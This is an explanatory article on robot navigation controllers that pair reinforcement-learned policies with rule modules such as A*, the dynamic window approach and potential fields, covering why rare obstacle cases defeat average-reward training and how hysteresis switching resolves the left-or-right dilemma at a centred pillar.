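# Robot controllers that combine a learned policy with fixed rules: why reinforcement learning misses rare obstacle cases and how rule modules cover them

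## The navigation task, learned policies and rule-based controllers

In mobile robotics, a hybrid controller uses both a learned policy and a rule module to drive one robot. The learned policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to a movement command. Engineers train it by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that uses numerical rewards to mark good and bad results. The rule module is a hand-written controller or planner, and it is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same output. Designers combine the two because learned policies often navigate well on average but fail in a few geometric situations, such as when an obstacle is directly in the path. In those situations, the rules either take over the driving or adjust the policy's command.

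Robots that face this problem carry stock in warehouses, deliver drugs in hospitals and inspect factories, according to the indoor navigation review *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance of Mobile Robots* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2026).

### The example task

A wheeled robot on a flat floor must reach a target without touching anything. Suppose the robot is a disc 0.4 metres across that drives at up to 0.5 metres per second and can turn on the spot. The target is 6 metres straight ahead, and a round pillar 1 metre across stands somewhere in the room. The robot's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, returns 36 distances, one for every 10 degrees of the circle, out to a range of 4 metres. The controller reads the sensor ten times a second and outputs a forward speed and a turning rate. A small drone that holds a constant height has much the same task, except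 that it can also move sideways.

At full speed the robot covers 5 centimetres per step, so a straight run in an empty room takes about 120 steps, or 12 seconds. Each run is limited to 600 steps, or one minute.

A run ends in success if the robot's centre comes within 0.2 metres of the target, in a collision if its body touches an obstacle, and in a timeout if neither happens before the time limit. The success, collision and timeout rates are the shares of test runs that end in each way. For example, if 200 test runs end in 184 successes, 10 collisions and 6 timeouts, the rates are 92, 5 and 3 per cent.

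None of these figures means much alone. A robot that never moves has a collision rate of zero and a timeout rate of 100 per cent. Shortening the time limit from 60 seconds to 20 would turn a slow, safe detour into a timeout even if the robot drove exactly the same way. Two success rates of 92 per cent are comparable only if the testers used similar time limits, target sizes and ways of placing the obstacles.

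### Learned policies

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online course, gives the standard reinforcement learning definitions of state and observation. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment, and an observation is a partial description. In the example, the state includes the positions of the robot, the target and the pillar, along with the robot's heading and speed. The observation is a list of 40 numbers: the 36 lidar distances, the distance and direction to the target, and the robot's two current speeds. That list leaves out the back of the pillar and anything thin that falls between two beams, which are 0.7 metres apart at the edge of the sensor's range. A chair leg may stay hidden there for a long time, though a pillar a metre wide will not. Zhao and colleagues therefore model indoor navigation as a partially observable Markov decision process, meaning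 a chain of decisions in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the robot observes only part of that state.

An action is the command the controller issues at each step, here the pair of speeds, and the policy determines which action to issue. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same observation, whereas a stochastic policy samples the action from a probability distribution. For continuous actions, this distribution is commonly a bell curve centred on a value the network computes. If the network outputs a turning rate of 10 degrees per second to the left with a spread of 3, the command on most steps will fall between 7 and 13. After training, engineers often send the centre value to the motors instead of sampling, which makes the policy deterministic in use.

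The reward is a number the robot receives after each action. According to Zhao and colleagues, rewards for obstacle avoidance usually have three components: a large bonus for arriving, a large penalty for colliding, and small graded amounts for heading the right way and keeping clear of obstacles. The example uses 100 points for arrival, minus 100 for a collision, and 10 points for every metre the robot moves closer to the target. A full-speed step straight towards the target then earns half a point. An episode is one run, from the start to whichever ending comes first.

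Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected discounted return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and they are zero after the episode ends. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. E is the average over all episodes the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability, which includes the probability of its starting layout.

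Even a small change in the discount factor γ affects how strongly training favours short routes over roundabout ones. With γ = 0.99, the 100 points for arriving at step 120 are worth 0.99¹²⁰ × 100, or about 30 points, at the start. The half-points for progress along the way add about 35, so a straight run in an empty room has a return of roughly 65. If a detour delays the arrival to step 150, the bonus shrinks from 30 points to 22. With γ = 0.999, the same delay reduces the bonus by less than 3 points, from about 89 to 86.

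Many algorithms also estimate a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy, and for the best possible policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. If a step earns 0.5 and the highest estimated value at the next state is 30, the action's value should be 0.5 + 0.99 × 30 = 30.2.

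Much of the research on navigation uses one of three algorithms. One is the deep Q-network (DQN), which outputs a Q-value for each of a fixed set of actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the robot takes the action with the largest Q-value except when it explores at random. Training moves the Q-values towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, using past steps drawn at random from a memory. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) applied this method, called experience replay, to video games.

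*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO gathers a batch of experience with the current policy and then makes several passes over it, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowering the rest. To keep each update small, the objective stops increasing once an action's probability has moved in the favourable direction by more than a set fraction of its old value, such as 20 per cent.

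*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) presents SAC, an algorithm that trains an actor network to output continuous commands and critic networks to estimate the value of those commands. Like DQN, it reuses stored experience. SAC adds a bonus to the reward for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's actions are, so that the policy keeps exploring and spreads its probability evenly over actions that look equally good.

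DQN suits a robot that chooses from a short list of commands, such as forward, left, right and stop. PPO can handle discrete or continuous actions, and SAC in its original form outputs continuous ones. A network trained with any of these algorithms needs no search while the robot drives, because it computes each command in a single pass from the 40 inputs to the two outputs.

### Rule-based controllers

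A navigation system usually has layers. *Hybrid Classical/RL Local Planner for Ground Robot Navigation* (Sharma, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes three. A global planner finds a route and marks it with waypoints, a local planner computes the velocity that takes the robot to the next waypoint, and a motion controller makes the motors deliver that velocity. A learned policy normally serves as the local planner, but rule-based methods exist for all three layers.

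A* search (pronounced "A star") is a global planner that divides a map of the floor into cells, say 10 centimetres across, and finds the shortest chain of free cells from start to target. For each cell, it adds the length of the best chain found so far to an estimate of the remaining distance, usually the straight line, and it extends the cell with the smallest sum first. A cell 2.0 metres along a chain with an estimated 4.5 metres left scores 6.5 and is extended before a cell that scores 7.1. Dijkstra's algorithm, from the 1950s, has no such estimate, and Niu and Dobretsov (2026), in *Bibliometric and Visualization Analysis of Path Planning and Trajectory Tracking Research*, credit the addition with greatly reducing the number of cells to search. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance, A* returns a shortest route on the grid. If there is no route, it runs out of cells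 and reports that none exists. A* is strongest in layouts where the robot must first move away from the target, such as a dead end, but it needs an accurate map.

Pure pursuit steers a vehicle along a path supplied by another program. *Implementation of the Pure Pursuit Path Tracking Algorithm* (Coulter, 1992) describes a controller that finds the point on the path nearest the vehicle, moves along the path to a point one "lookahead distance" l from the vehicle, and steers along the circular arc that joins the two. If that point lies a distance x to one side of the vehicle's centre line, the arc's radius is l²/2x. With a lookahead of 1 metre and a point 0.2 metres to the left, the radius is 2.5 metres, and at half a metre per second the robot turns left at about 11 degrees per second. A longer lookahead brings the vehicle back to the path more gently but cuts the corners of a winding one.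 The method is simple and tolerates poor settings. Coulter found that the team's vehicle had followed most of its paths even though some parts of its code used a lookahead of 18 metres and others used 4.5. But pure pursuit does not account for obstacles, skidding or the lag in the steering.

The dynamic window approach (DWA) is a local planner that handles obstacles. In *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance*, Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1996) search over pairs of forward speed and turning rate. The planner first keeps only the pairs that the robot can reach within a short interval. A robot that moves at 0.40 metres per second and can change speed by 0.5 metres per second every second can reach speeds from 0.35 to 0.45 a tenth of a second later. Next, the planner discards any pair that would not let the robot stop in time. If the pillar is 0.18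 metres away along some arc, it discards speeds above 0.42 for that arc, because braking from them takes more than 0.18 metres. It then scores the remaining pairs on progress towards the target, forward speed and distance to the next obstacle, and picks the pair with the highest score. This lets the robot drive fast within its physical limits. However, each candidate is a single arc, and Sharma and colleagues point out that going round an obstacle and back to the route takes three. Designers therefore usually put a global planner above DWA. *Predictive Collision Avoidance for the Dynamic Window Approach*, by Missura and Bennewitz, calls this arrangement the state of the art but notes that neither layer predicts how other objects will move.

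Artificial potential fields replace the search with a sum of imaginary forces, in which the target pulls the robot and obstacles push it away. In *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, Koren and Borenstein (1991) describe a grid version in which every cell that may contain an obstacle pushes with a force that grows with the certainty of the detection and falls with the square of the distance. The target pulls with constant strength, and the robot steers in the direction of the total force. For example, if the target pulls straight ahead with a force of 1 and an obstacle 45 degrees to the left pushes with 0.6, the total points 36 degrees to the right.

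Potential fields require so little arithmetic that they run very fast. In *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, Khatib (1986) used the method on a robot arm, with a control loop that repeated 225 times a second on the minicomputers of the day. Potential fields are good for reacting quickly to nearby objects, but, as Khatib acknowledged, the forces can cancel and leave the robot stuck short of its target.

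Model predictive control (MPC) requires more computation. At every step, the controller uses a mathematical model of the robot to plan a sequence of commands over a short period, for example the next two seconds. It chooses the sequence with the lowest cost that respects the limits on speed, acceleration and clearance. The robot carries out only the first step of the sequence, and a tenth of a second later the controller repeats the computation with fresh measurements. With two commands per step and twenty steps, it must solve for 40 unknowns ten times a second. DWA also simulates ahead, but it holds one command constant throughout, so it finds only single arcs. Niu and Dobretsov consider pure pursuit suited to basic driving, and MPC suited to vehicles that must track a path precisely at high speed. Zhao and colleagues note that MPC requires heavy computation among many moving obstacles and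 depends on the accuracy of the model.

At the bottom sits PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative. It computes a correction from the error e, the gap between the value an engineer wants and the value a sensor reports:

u = Kₚ · e + Kᵢ · (sum of e over time) + K_d · (rate of change of e)

The three K's are constants the engineer tunes. If the robot should be moving at 0.50 metres per second and is moving at 0.45, the first term adds motor power in proportion to the gap of 0.05. The second term builds up while any gap persists, so the robot still reaches its target speed on a sloping floor. The third damps the response to prevent overshoot. PID holds a speed, a heading or a drone's height steady, while the layers above it choose where to go.

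All of these can serve as a rule module, because an engineer who knows the inputs can work out the output in advance. Some MPC solvers stop when their computing time runs out and return the best answer so far, so they may give different commands on a fast computer and a slow one. Running the solver for a fixed number of iterations removes this difference.

### Other meanings of "hybrid"

Sharma and colleagues use "hybrid" in the sense given at the start, for a planner that switches between DWA and a policy trained with SAC. Other papers use the word in different senses, and a literature search returns them all together.

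In control theory, a hybrid system is one whose state both flows (changes continuously) and jumps (changes instantly). The usual example is a bouncing ball, whose height and speed change smoothly in the air and whose velocity reverses instantly when it hits the floor. The mathematical model has a differential equation for the flow, a formula for the jump, and two sets of states that determine when each applies. A robot that switches between a policy and a rule module fits this description, since its position flows while the record of which part is driving jumps. Most hybrid systems in this mathematical sense, though, have no learned component.

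Machine-learning papers also use "hybrid" for a combination of two learning algorithms, such as a DQN that picks the next waypoint and a SAC policy that drives to it. Both parts are learned, so such a system has no rule module. Roboticists have also used the word for methods with no learned part. *A Hybrid Collision Avoidance Method For Mobile Robots* by Fox, Burgard and colleagues (1998) uses it for combining live sensor readings with a stored map, so that the robot can avoid obstacles its sensors miss.

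Controllers that use rules only during training are a borderline case. An engineer may, for instance, first train the network to copy the commands of a potential field. After training, the network drives the robot alone, so the controller is a learned policy like any other.

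## Why training for average reward leaves rare cases unsolved

A learned policy can earn a high average return and still fail often in a few situations. In *Zipfian environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Chan, Lampinen and colleagues trained simulated agents to respond to 50 objects, some of which appeared thousands of times more often than others. One agent scored almost perfectly when tested on the same mix of objects as in training, but it responded correctly to the ten rarest objects less than 60 per cent of the time.

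### What counts as a rare case

A rare case is a situation that seldom occurs in training or operation and in which the policy fails far more often than usual. Applying this definition requires a numerical limit for each condition. For the example robot, reasonable limits are less than 1 per cent of training or operation and a failure rate at least ten times the rate elsewhere.

Suppose the robot drives 10,000 episodes. In 2,000 of them it must pass a narrow doorway, and it fails 300 times, or 15 per cent. In another 20 a thin post stands in its way, and it fails 16 times, or 80 per cent. In the remaining 7,980 it fails 80 times, or 1 per cent. The doorway is a hard but common case, and the post is a rare one. The overall success rate is 96 per cent. Eliminating the post failures would raise it by 0.16 of a percentage point, and eliminating the doorway failures would raise it by 3 points,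 so anyone who goes by the average will work on the doorway.

The share also depends on where the robot works. In a warehouse with posts along the aisles, it might meet the post layout in one run in 10 instead of one in 500. The same policy would then fail in 8 per cent of runs because of posts alone.

A situation that never occurs in training contributes nothing to the average reward, so the policy has to extrapolate when it meets one. Wilson (2026), in *Analysis and Improvement of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Mobile Robot Navigation*, trained a simulated robot with SAC until it succeeded in every test run on its training layouts. With four static obstacles instead of two, it collided in every run. But the policy still succeeded in every run when Wilson enlarged the arena or moved the obstacles, so unfamiliar situations do not always cause failure.

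At least five causes can produce a rare case. They need different remedies, so an engineer who addresses the wrong cause may see no improvement.

### The objective

Sometimes the reward itself favours the crash. Suppose success is worth 100 points and a crash costs 20. A box occasionally stands behind a blind corner, and a robot that takes the corner at full speed hits it. Slowing down at every corner prevents the crash but costs 0.2 points per episode in lost time. If the box is there in a share p of episodes, the average returns are:

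Fast policy: 100(1 − p) − 20p = 100 − 120p

Careful policy: 100 − 0.2 = 99.8

The fast policy has the higher average reward when 120p is less than 0.2, so when p is below about 0.17 per cent, or one episode in 600. At one in 1,000, it averages 99.88 points and the other policy averages 99.80. Even a flawless training algorithm with unlimited data would therefore produce the fast policy at that rate, although it crashes.

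This result depends on caution lowering the robot's reward in every episode. If the robot could detect the box in time, it would lose 0.2 points only when the box was there and would avoid losing 120, so slowing down would be worthwhile however rarely the box appeared.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that published reward functions for self-driving cars could be very lenient about crashes. Of nine that allowed the comparison, seven scored a car that crashes halfway to its destination higher than one that stays parked. The review also calculated how often a car could crash before each function rated driving no better than staying parked. For all nine, that crash rate was at least as high as a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17, although one of the functions came from a racing game. The reward in the blind-corner example is lenient too. If staying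 parked scores zero, driving scores higher on average as long as the robot succeeds in more than one run out of six.

One remedy is to train for the bad outcomes instead of the average. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean return over the worst episodes, for example the worst tenth. *Return Capping* (2025) and *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) both test this approach in small mazes where the short route crosses a zone with a random penalty. In the 2026 version, each step subtracts 1 point, and the risky cell adds a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 30. The short route therefore has the best average return, but in the worst tenth of draws the random amount averages about minus 53 points, so a detour of a few extra steps has a much better CVaR.

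CVaR has its own problems. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes "blindness to success": in one such maze, up to 90 per cent of runs reached neither the target nor the guarded zone, so they all had the same low return. An algorithm that uses only the worst tenth of runs then learns nothing, because their returns are identical and the successful runs are left out. The standard CVaR method failed for this reason in the 2026 maze, though a newer version quickly learned the safe route. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019) trained a driving network with a CVaR loss, and the network behaved more safely in rare events but performed worse in common ones.

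Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does not remove the threshold in the blind-corner example either. Averaging over only the worst tenth of episodes makes the crash count ten times as much, but the fast policy still scores better unless the box appears more than once in 6,000 episodes.

### Sampling

Even with the right objective, training may never include the rare case. If a layout comes up once in 10,000 episodes on average and training lasts 5,000 episodes, the chance that it never appears is (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. Training would need about 30,000 episodes for a 95 per cent chance that the layout appears at least once, and a million episodes for it to appear 100 times on average.

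The rules for ending an episode also affect what the robot experiences. If every collision sends it back to the start, it gets little practice with whatever lies beyond the first difficult obstacle. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) compared this usual setup with one that allows several collisions before a full reset. With the same training budget, allowing several collisions gave higher success rates in both simulated environments, mainly because the robot learned faster early on.

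When the rare layout does appear, ordinary experience can drown it out. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, call this problem the curse of rarity. They define the rarity r of an event with probability p as

r = −log₁₀ p

so an event that occurs once in 10,000 samples has a rarity of 4. A policy-gradient algorithm such as PPO averages over a batch of samples to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to change the network's weights. Liu and Feng consider the situation where ordinary samples contribute nothing to the gradient on average. In any finite batch they still contribute noise. Under this condition and one other, the variance of the usual estimate is at least 10ʳ times the variance of an estimate that sets the ordinary contributions to zero.

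For example, suppose one sample in a batch of 10,000 shows the rare event, and each sample's contribution has a typical size of 1. The rare sample moves the average by 1/10,000, or 0.0001. The random contributions of the other samples move it by about 1/√10,000, or 0.01, which is 100 times as much. Reducing this noise to the size of the rare sample's effect would take about 100 million samples. If the engineer sets the ordinary contributions to zero, the noise in the original batch falls to about 0.0001.

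The other condition is that rare and ordinary samples have contributions of similar size. Liu and Feng expect this to hold best at the start of training, when the network's weights are still random. But at that stage the robot is also learning from ordinary episodes how to reach the target, so the average contribution of those episodes is far from zero. The theorem fits better once the robot handles ordinary layouts well and only the rare ones remain. The growth that Liu and Feng call "exponential" is also less dramatic than it sounds, because r is a logarithm and 10ʳ equals 1/p.

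The problem gets worse as the policy improves, because a safer car has fewer dangerous moments to learn from. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), a preprint by Liu and Feng, reports that in driving perception, ordinary data often outnumber safety-critical data by more than a million to one, while the usual rebalancing methods handle ratios of less than a thousand to one. The preprint also notes that training needs near misses as well as crashes, so that the algorithm can compare what went right with what went wrong.

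Presenting the rare case more often fixes a sampling failure, and this is easy in a simulator if the engineer knows what to present. Changing the search method may also help, although no method can learn from a layout that never appears in its episodes. *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (Ecoffet and André, 2021) studied an agent that must find a willing partner among many unwilling ones. Policy gradients did worse as willing partners became rarer, but an evolution strategy, which searches over whole policies without using gradients, was unaffected.

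### Approximation

Training can fail on a rare case even when every update includes it. Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2018), in *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found this with a simulated running robot. The robot was rewarded for running at a speed of 2 in 98 per cent of episodes, and at a speed of 4, with a large bonus, in the other 2 per cent. Ordinary training settled on a policy that ignored the 2 per cent. Their own method adjusted how often the simulator presented the unusual target, eventually raising its share to about 60 per cent, and reached a much higher average return on the original mix. Since a policy with a higher average return existed, the objective did not cause the failure.

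Paul and colleagues also tried a version that included both targets in every update, weighted by their true frequencies, so that bad luck in sampling the targets could not affect the result. It still did far worse than their method. The rare case, with a weight of 2 per cent, had too little influence on the updates to pull the policy away from the common solution.

A neural network makes rare cases harder to learn because it uses the same weights for every situation, so an update for one observation also changes its output for similar ones. For example, two kinds of gap might produce slightly different lidar readings. The robot should take one at 0.5 metres per second and the other, which has a fragile display beside it, at 0.1. If the network gives the same output for both and the fragile kind makes up one example in 10,000, the speed with the smallest average squared error is 0.49996 metres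 per second. Training on equal numbers of both kinds changes that speed to 0.3, which is needlessly slow for the first gap and too fast for the second.

To fix this, the network must be able to tell the two cases apart, and the rare one must have enough weight in the training updates. A larger network or more informative inputs can help it distinguish them. A rule module avoids the compromise because it can have its own command for the small region.

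To separate the effect of skewed data from that of reinforcement learning, Chan and colleagues trained an agent to approach a named object and an ordinary image classifier to state whether the object was on the left or the right. Both scored 100 per cent on the training mix. On the rarest objects, the agent scored 66 per cent and the classifier 64 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. The classifier's training involved no rewards or exploration, so skewed data was enough to make a neural network fail on rare objects.

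Remedies that do not require a list of rare cases have partly worked. On a harder task in the same work, prioritised experience replay, which repeats the most surprising experiences more often, raised the score on rare objects from 0.36 to 0.44. *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments* (Fernandes, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) added a memory that identifies unusual states and keeps them for longer. An agent with this memory did better on rare trials than the standard agent, and better than an agent with a similar memory filled with randomly chosen states.

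### Observation

Two situations that need different actions may look the same to the robot. Lidar light passes through clean glass, so a closed glass door can produce the same 36 distances as an open doorway. A deterministic policy then gives the same command for both, and more training cannot change that. A localisation error has a similar effect because the robot may be much nearer to an obstacle than its estimated position suggests.

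Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, deliberately created this problem. A simulated robot arm had to reach a target past two pillars, and its policy received no information about them. The pillars stood in roughly the same places every time, so the policy could learn where to avoid them, but it could not detect a change in their size. When Hao increased their radius from the 30 millimetres used in training to 55, policies trained without a safety margin reached the target safely in fewer than 10 per cent of runs.

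The direct remedy is an extra sensor, such as sonar for the glass door. Memory can be enough when the missing information shows up over time. For example, a chair leg that stood between two lidar beams will eventually fall within one of them as the robot moves. If neither is available, the robot can keep a margin wide enough for the worst case. Hao added a penalty for coming within 80 millimetres of a pillar, and the safe success rate stayed above 88 per cent at every pillar size tested. However, the arm's path was about 19 per cent longer, whether the pillars were thick or thin.

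### Transfer

A policy may handle a layout in simulation but fail on the physical vehicle because the two behave differently. At 0.5 metres per second, with braking of 0.5 metres per second squared, the example robot stops in 0.25 metres. If the policy brakes 0.30 metres before the pillar, the simulated robot stops with 5 centimetres to spare. If the real brakes respond 0.2 seconds late, the robot travels another 10 centimetres before it starts to slow down, and it hits the pillar at about 0.22 metres per second. The same delay would do no harm in open space, so average performance could stay high.

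Wind can make a trained policy fail at an obstacle it avoids in still air. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone with PPO and had it fly round a single tree 20 times in each wind condition. It succeeded every time in still air, 95 per cent of the time at 4.5 metres per second, 55 per cent at 9 and 40 per cent at 18. The policy and the tree were the same throughout, so the wind accounts for the drop, though the exact percentages are uncertain with 20 flights per condition. Even in still air, the drone passed closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, which left little room for error.

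Engineers can reduce the mismatch between simulator and vehicle by measuring the vehicle and correcting the simulator, by varying conditions such as wind and brake delay during training, or by continuing training on the vehicle. A policy need not lose much performance when it moves out of simulation. Fan, Long and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Distributed Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the real world contains endless situations that a simulator lacks, but they also moved a policy trained on simulated discs to square physical robots twice the size without retuning it.

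### Larger crash penalties

When the objective is the cause, the engineer can fix the problem by raising the crash penalty. In the blind-corner example, with a crash penalty of P, the fast policy is better only while p is below 0.2/(100 + P). Raising P from 20 to 1,000 lowers this threshold from one episode in 600 to one in 5,500. Lowering it to one in a million requires a P of about 200,000.

Raising the crash penalty affects the other causes differently. It has no effect on layouts that never appear in training, or on crashes that happen only on the physical vehicle. If the robot cannot tell a glass door from an open doorway, a larger penalty makes it more hesitant at both. When a crash with a reward of minus 200,000 appears in a batch, it outweighs everything else in that update, but the next update includes no such crash.

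High penalties can also teach a robot to do nothing. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* acknowledges that a car which still drives badly may learn, correctly, that it should not drive at all. In *Trajectory First* (2025), a robot had to press a button. Policies from the baseline method stopped touching the button when the researchers greatly increased the collision penalty. Wilson suggests watching for many timeouts with few collisions as a sign of this freezing. Freezing can be avoided in at least some tasks. The driving review proposes starting with a small penalty and raising it as the policy improves, and in the button task, a method that first found successful movements solved the task despite the high penalty.

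Another weakness is that a crash penalty scores a near miss the same as a drive with plenty of room, as *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. If detours take extra time, the best policy passes as close to the obstacle as it can. Hao's policies trained without the margin term came within 9.6 millimetres of the pillars, compared with 47.9 millimetres for those trained with it. Making the collision penalty 25 to 50 times larger produced a margin in only one or two of ten training runs. The margin term improved results even for policies that received the pillars' positions and clearances, so missing information was not the only reason for the close passes.

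Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, object to fixed penalties on more general grounds. A penalty sets how much the controller will sacrifice other goals to avoid a crash, whereas the engineer usually wants a limit, such as at most one crash in 10,000 runs. Finding a penalty that produces that limit may take many full training runs. They recommend stating the limit as a constraint and solving the constrained problem directly. But the algorithm still has to estimate how often crashes happen, which is difficult when they are rare. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) points out that the constrained methods of the time were built for costs that occur often in training. If the true crash rate is one in 10,000, a batch of 1,000 episodes contains no crash about 90 per cent of the time, and the constraint then appears to be satisfied.

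## An obstacle straight ahead and the choice between left and right

A larger crash penalty does not help a policy choose between two detours that avoid the crash equally well. The policy faces this choice when a single pillar stands on the straight line to the target. In a cluttered room, one side usually offers more space or a shorter route, and the better side is clear from the sensor readings. With one pillar in the centre, the left half of the room mirrors the right half, and a shift of a centimetre can change which side is better. A policy that handles cluttered rooms may therefore still drive into a lone pillar.

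In *Stability and Stabilization*, Sontag illustrates the problem with a dog, a cat that stays still, and a rectangular obstacle between them. If the dog's direction depends only on where it is standing, the decision must change abruptly from left to right at some place.

### Why some start must fail

Suppose the example drone flies towards a square pillar 1 metre wide at a constant 0.5 metres per second. It starts somewhere on a line across the room, 3 metres in front of the pillar, and a deterministic policy with no memory sets its sideways speed from its position. The argument has five premises:

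1. The command changes continuously with position, so a small enough shift in position changes it as little as one likes. This is true of an ordinary neural network whose output goes straight to the motors. Two drones that start close enough together therefore stay close together all the way to the pillar.
2. If the drone passes on the left with 5 centimetres to spare, every start close enough to that one leads to a path less than 5 centimetres away, which also passes on the left. The starts that pass left therefore form an open set, meaning that each one has a small neighbourhood of starts that do the same. So do the starts that pass right.
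3. Each start leads to one path, and that path passes the pillar on one side only, so the two sets are disjoint.
4. At least one start passes left and at least one passes right.
5. The starting line is connected, meaning that it has no gaps, and a connected region cannot be the union of two non-empty, disjoint open sets.

The fifth premise holds because, along the line from a start where the robot passes the obstacle on the right to one where it passes on the left, the unbroken run of right-hand starts must end at some point. From that point the robot cannot pass on the right, because it would then also pass on the right from starts just beyond it. It cannot pass on the left either, because it would then also pass on the left from starts just before it.

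So from at least one starting point, the drone passes the pillar on neither side, and because it cannot slow down, it hits the pillar. A robot that controls its forward speed might instead stop in front of the pillar and time out. It also times out if a safety filter brings it to a complete stop.

How many starting positions fail depends on how sharply the policy reacts. Suppose the drone's sideways speed is k times its distance from the centre line, up to 0.5 metres per second, and it must be about 0.7 metres off the line to clear the pillar, which it reaches after 6 seconds. With k = 0.5 per second, the distance grows about 20-fold in that time, so the drone fails if it starts within 3.5 centimetres of the line. With k = 2 per second, it fails only if it starts within about a hundredth of a millimetre. Training can narrow this band by making the policy react more sharply, but the sideways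 command on the line itself is still zero.

A policy that always passes on the left avoids the problem on this starting line because it violates the fourth premise, but it takes long detours from starting points on the far right. It also cannot succeed from everywhere in the room. Sontag cites a theorem by Milnor that if a continuous controller of this kind brings the robot to a target, the starting points from which it succeeds form a region that can be smoothly stretched into the whole plane. A floor with a pillar-shaped hole cannot be stretched this way, so the policy fails from starting points elsewhere on the floor.

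A fixed preference for one side can also emerge from training. In *ProDapt* (2025), policies without a long memory of earlier collisions drifted to the right until they met an obstacle, then followed its edge. This got them past simple obstacles, but they took longer than necessary when the way was clear. At an elbow-shaped obstacle that was too long to pass on the right, they looped endlessly.

### When the command can jump

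A DQN policy does not have to satisfy the first premise. It picks the command with the highest Q-value, so it can steer fully left at one position and fully right at the next. The robot may then get past the obstacle from every starting position, on one side or the other, as long as its sensors are exact.

A critical point is a position from which an arbitrarily small shift changes the policy's choice between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. Near such a point, a small sensor error can reverse the command.

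Suppose the drone is 2 centimetres left of the centre line, and each step moves it 5 centimetres towards whichever side its sensor indicates. If the sensor is off by 5 centimetres to the right, it reads 3 centimetres right, and the drone moves to 3 centimetres right of the line. If the next error is 5 centimetres to the left, the sensor reads 2 centimetres left, and the drone moves back to where it started. As long as the errors keep alternating, the drone flies straight at the pillar while steering hard at every step.

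Continuous controllers are vulnerable too. *Data-Assisted Vision-Based Hybrid Control for Robust Stabilization with Obstacle Avoidance* (Murillo-González and Poveda, 2022) considers a robot that estimates its position from camera images and follows a smooth potential field. It shows that, however small the limit on the estimation error, some sequence of errors within that limit keeps the robot next to the boundary between starting positions that lead it left around the obstacle and those that lead it right, while it moves through the surrounding area.

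de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, produced such a crash with a trained policy. Their simulated vehicle crossed an area 3 units long and 3 units wide, with an obstacle between it and a target at the far end. Its forward speed was always 1, and a DQN chose its sideways speed from five values: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The reward was the same at mirror-image positions on either side of the centre line, y = 0. After training, the policy steered left when y was positive and right when it was negative.

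The researchers then added noise of magnitude 0.1 to the measured y. Starting from y = 0.15, the vehicle passed on the left, from y = −0.15 it passed on the right, and from y = 0 it crashed into the obstacle. The critical points lay around x = 0.4 on the centre line, where x is the distance travelled. These are single simulated runs, so they show that the crash can happen but not how often.

A second task, which used PPO and continuous commands, had a similar result. The policy had to move a point around a circle to a target. When the point started exactly opposite the target, the clockwise and anticlockwise routes were equally short, and with noise of 0.1 the point was still near its starting place after 4 seconds.

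### Committing to a side with hysteresis

De Priester and colleagues propose a remedy called HyRL, a switching rule with hysteresis. The rule keeps the current choice until the evidence against that choice passes a margin. A thermostat works this way if it turns the heating on at 19 degrees, turns it off at 21, and changes nothing in between.

HyRL starts from an ordinary trained policy and searches for its critical points. A follow-up paper, *MultiHyRL* (de Priester, Bell and colleagues, 2024), describes a search method in detail. The method lays a grid over the space and, around each grid point, picks pairs of starting points at equal distances on opposite sides. It simulates both starting points and adds up how far their paths diverge. Grid points with large totals are candidates, and the search repeats around them with smaller and smaller distances.

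The critical points divide the space into a left half and a right half, and HyRL extends each half a little way across the boundary. It runs the simulation backwards in time from near the critical points and adds the places this motion reaches on the other side. In the circle task, half a second of backward motion extended each half about 23 degrees past the critical point. The critical points now lie inside the overlap between the two regions.

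The same learning algorithm then trains one new policy for each region. One always passes the obstacle on the left and the other on the right, so neither network has to reproduce an abrupt change of direction. De Priester and colleagues expect this second round of training to be no more demanding than the first, since each new policy can start from the original network and has an easier task.

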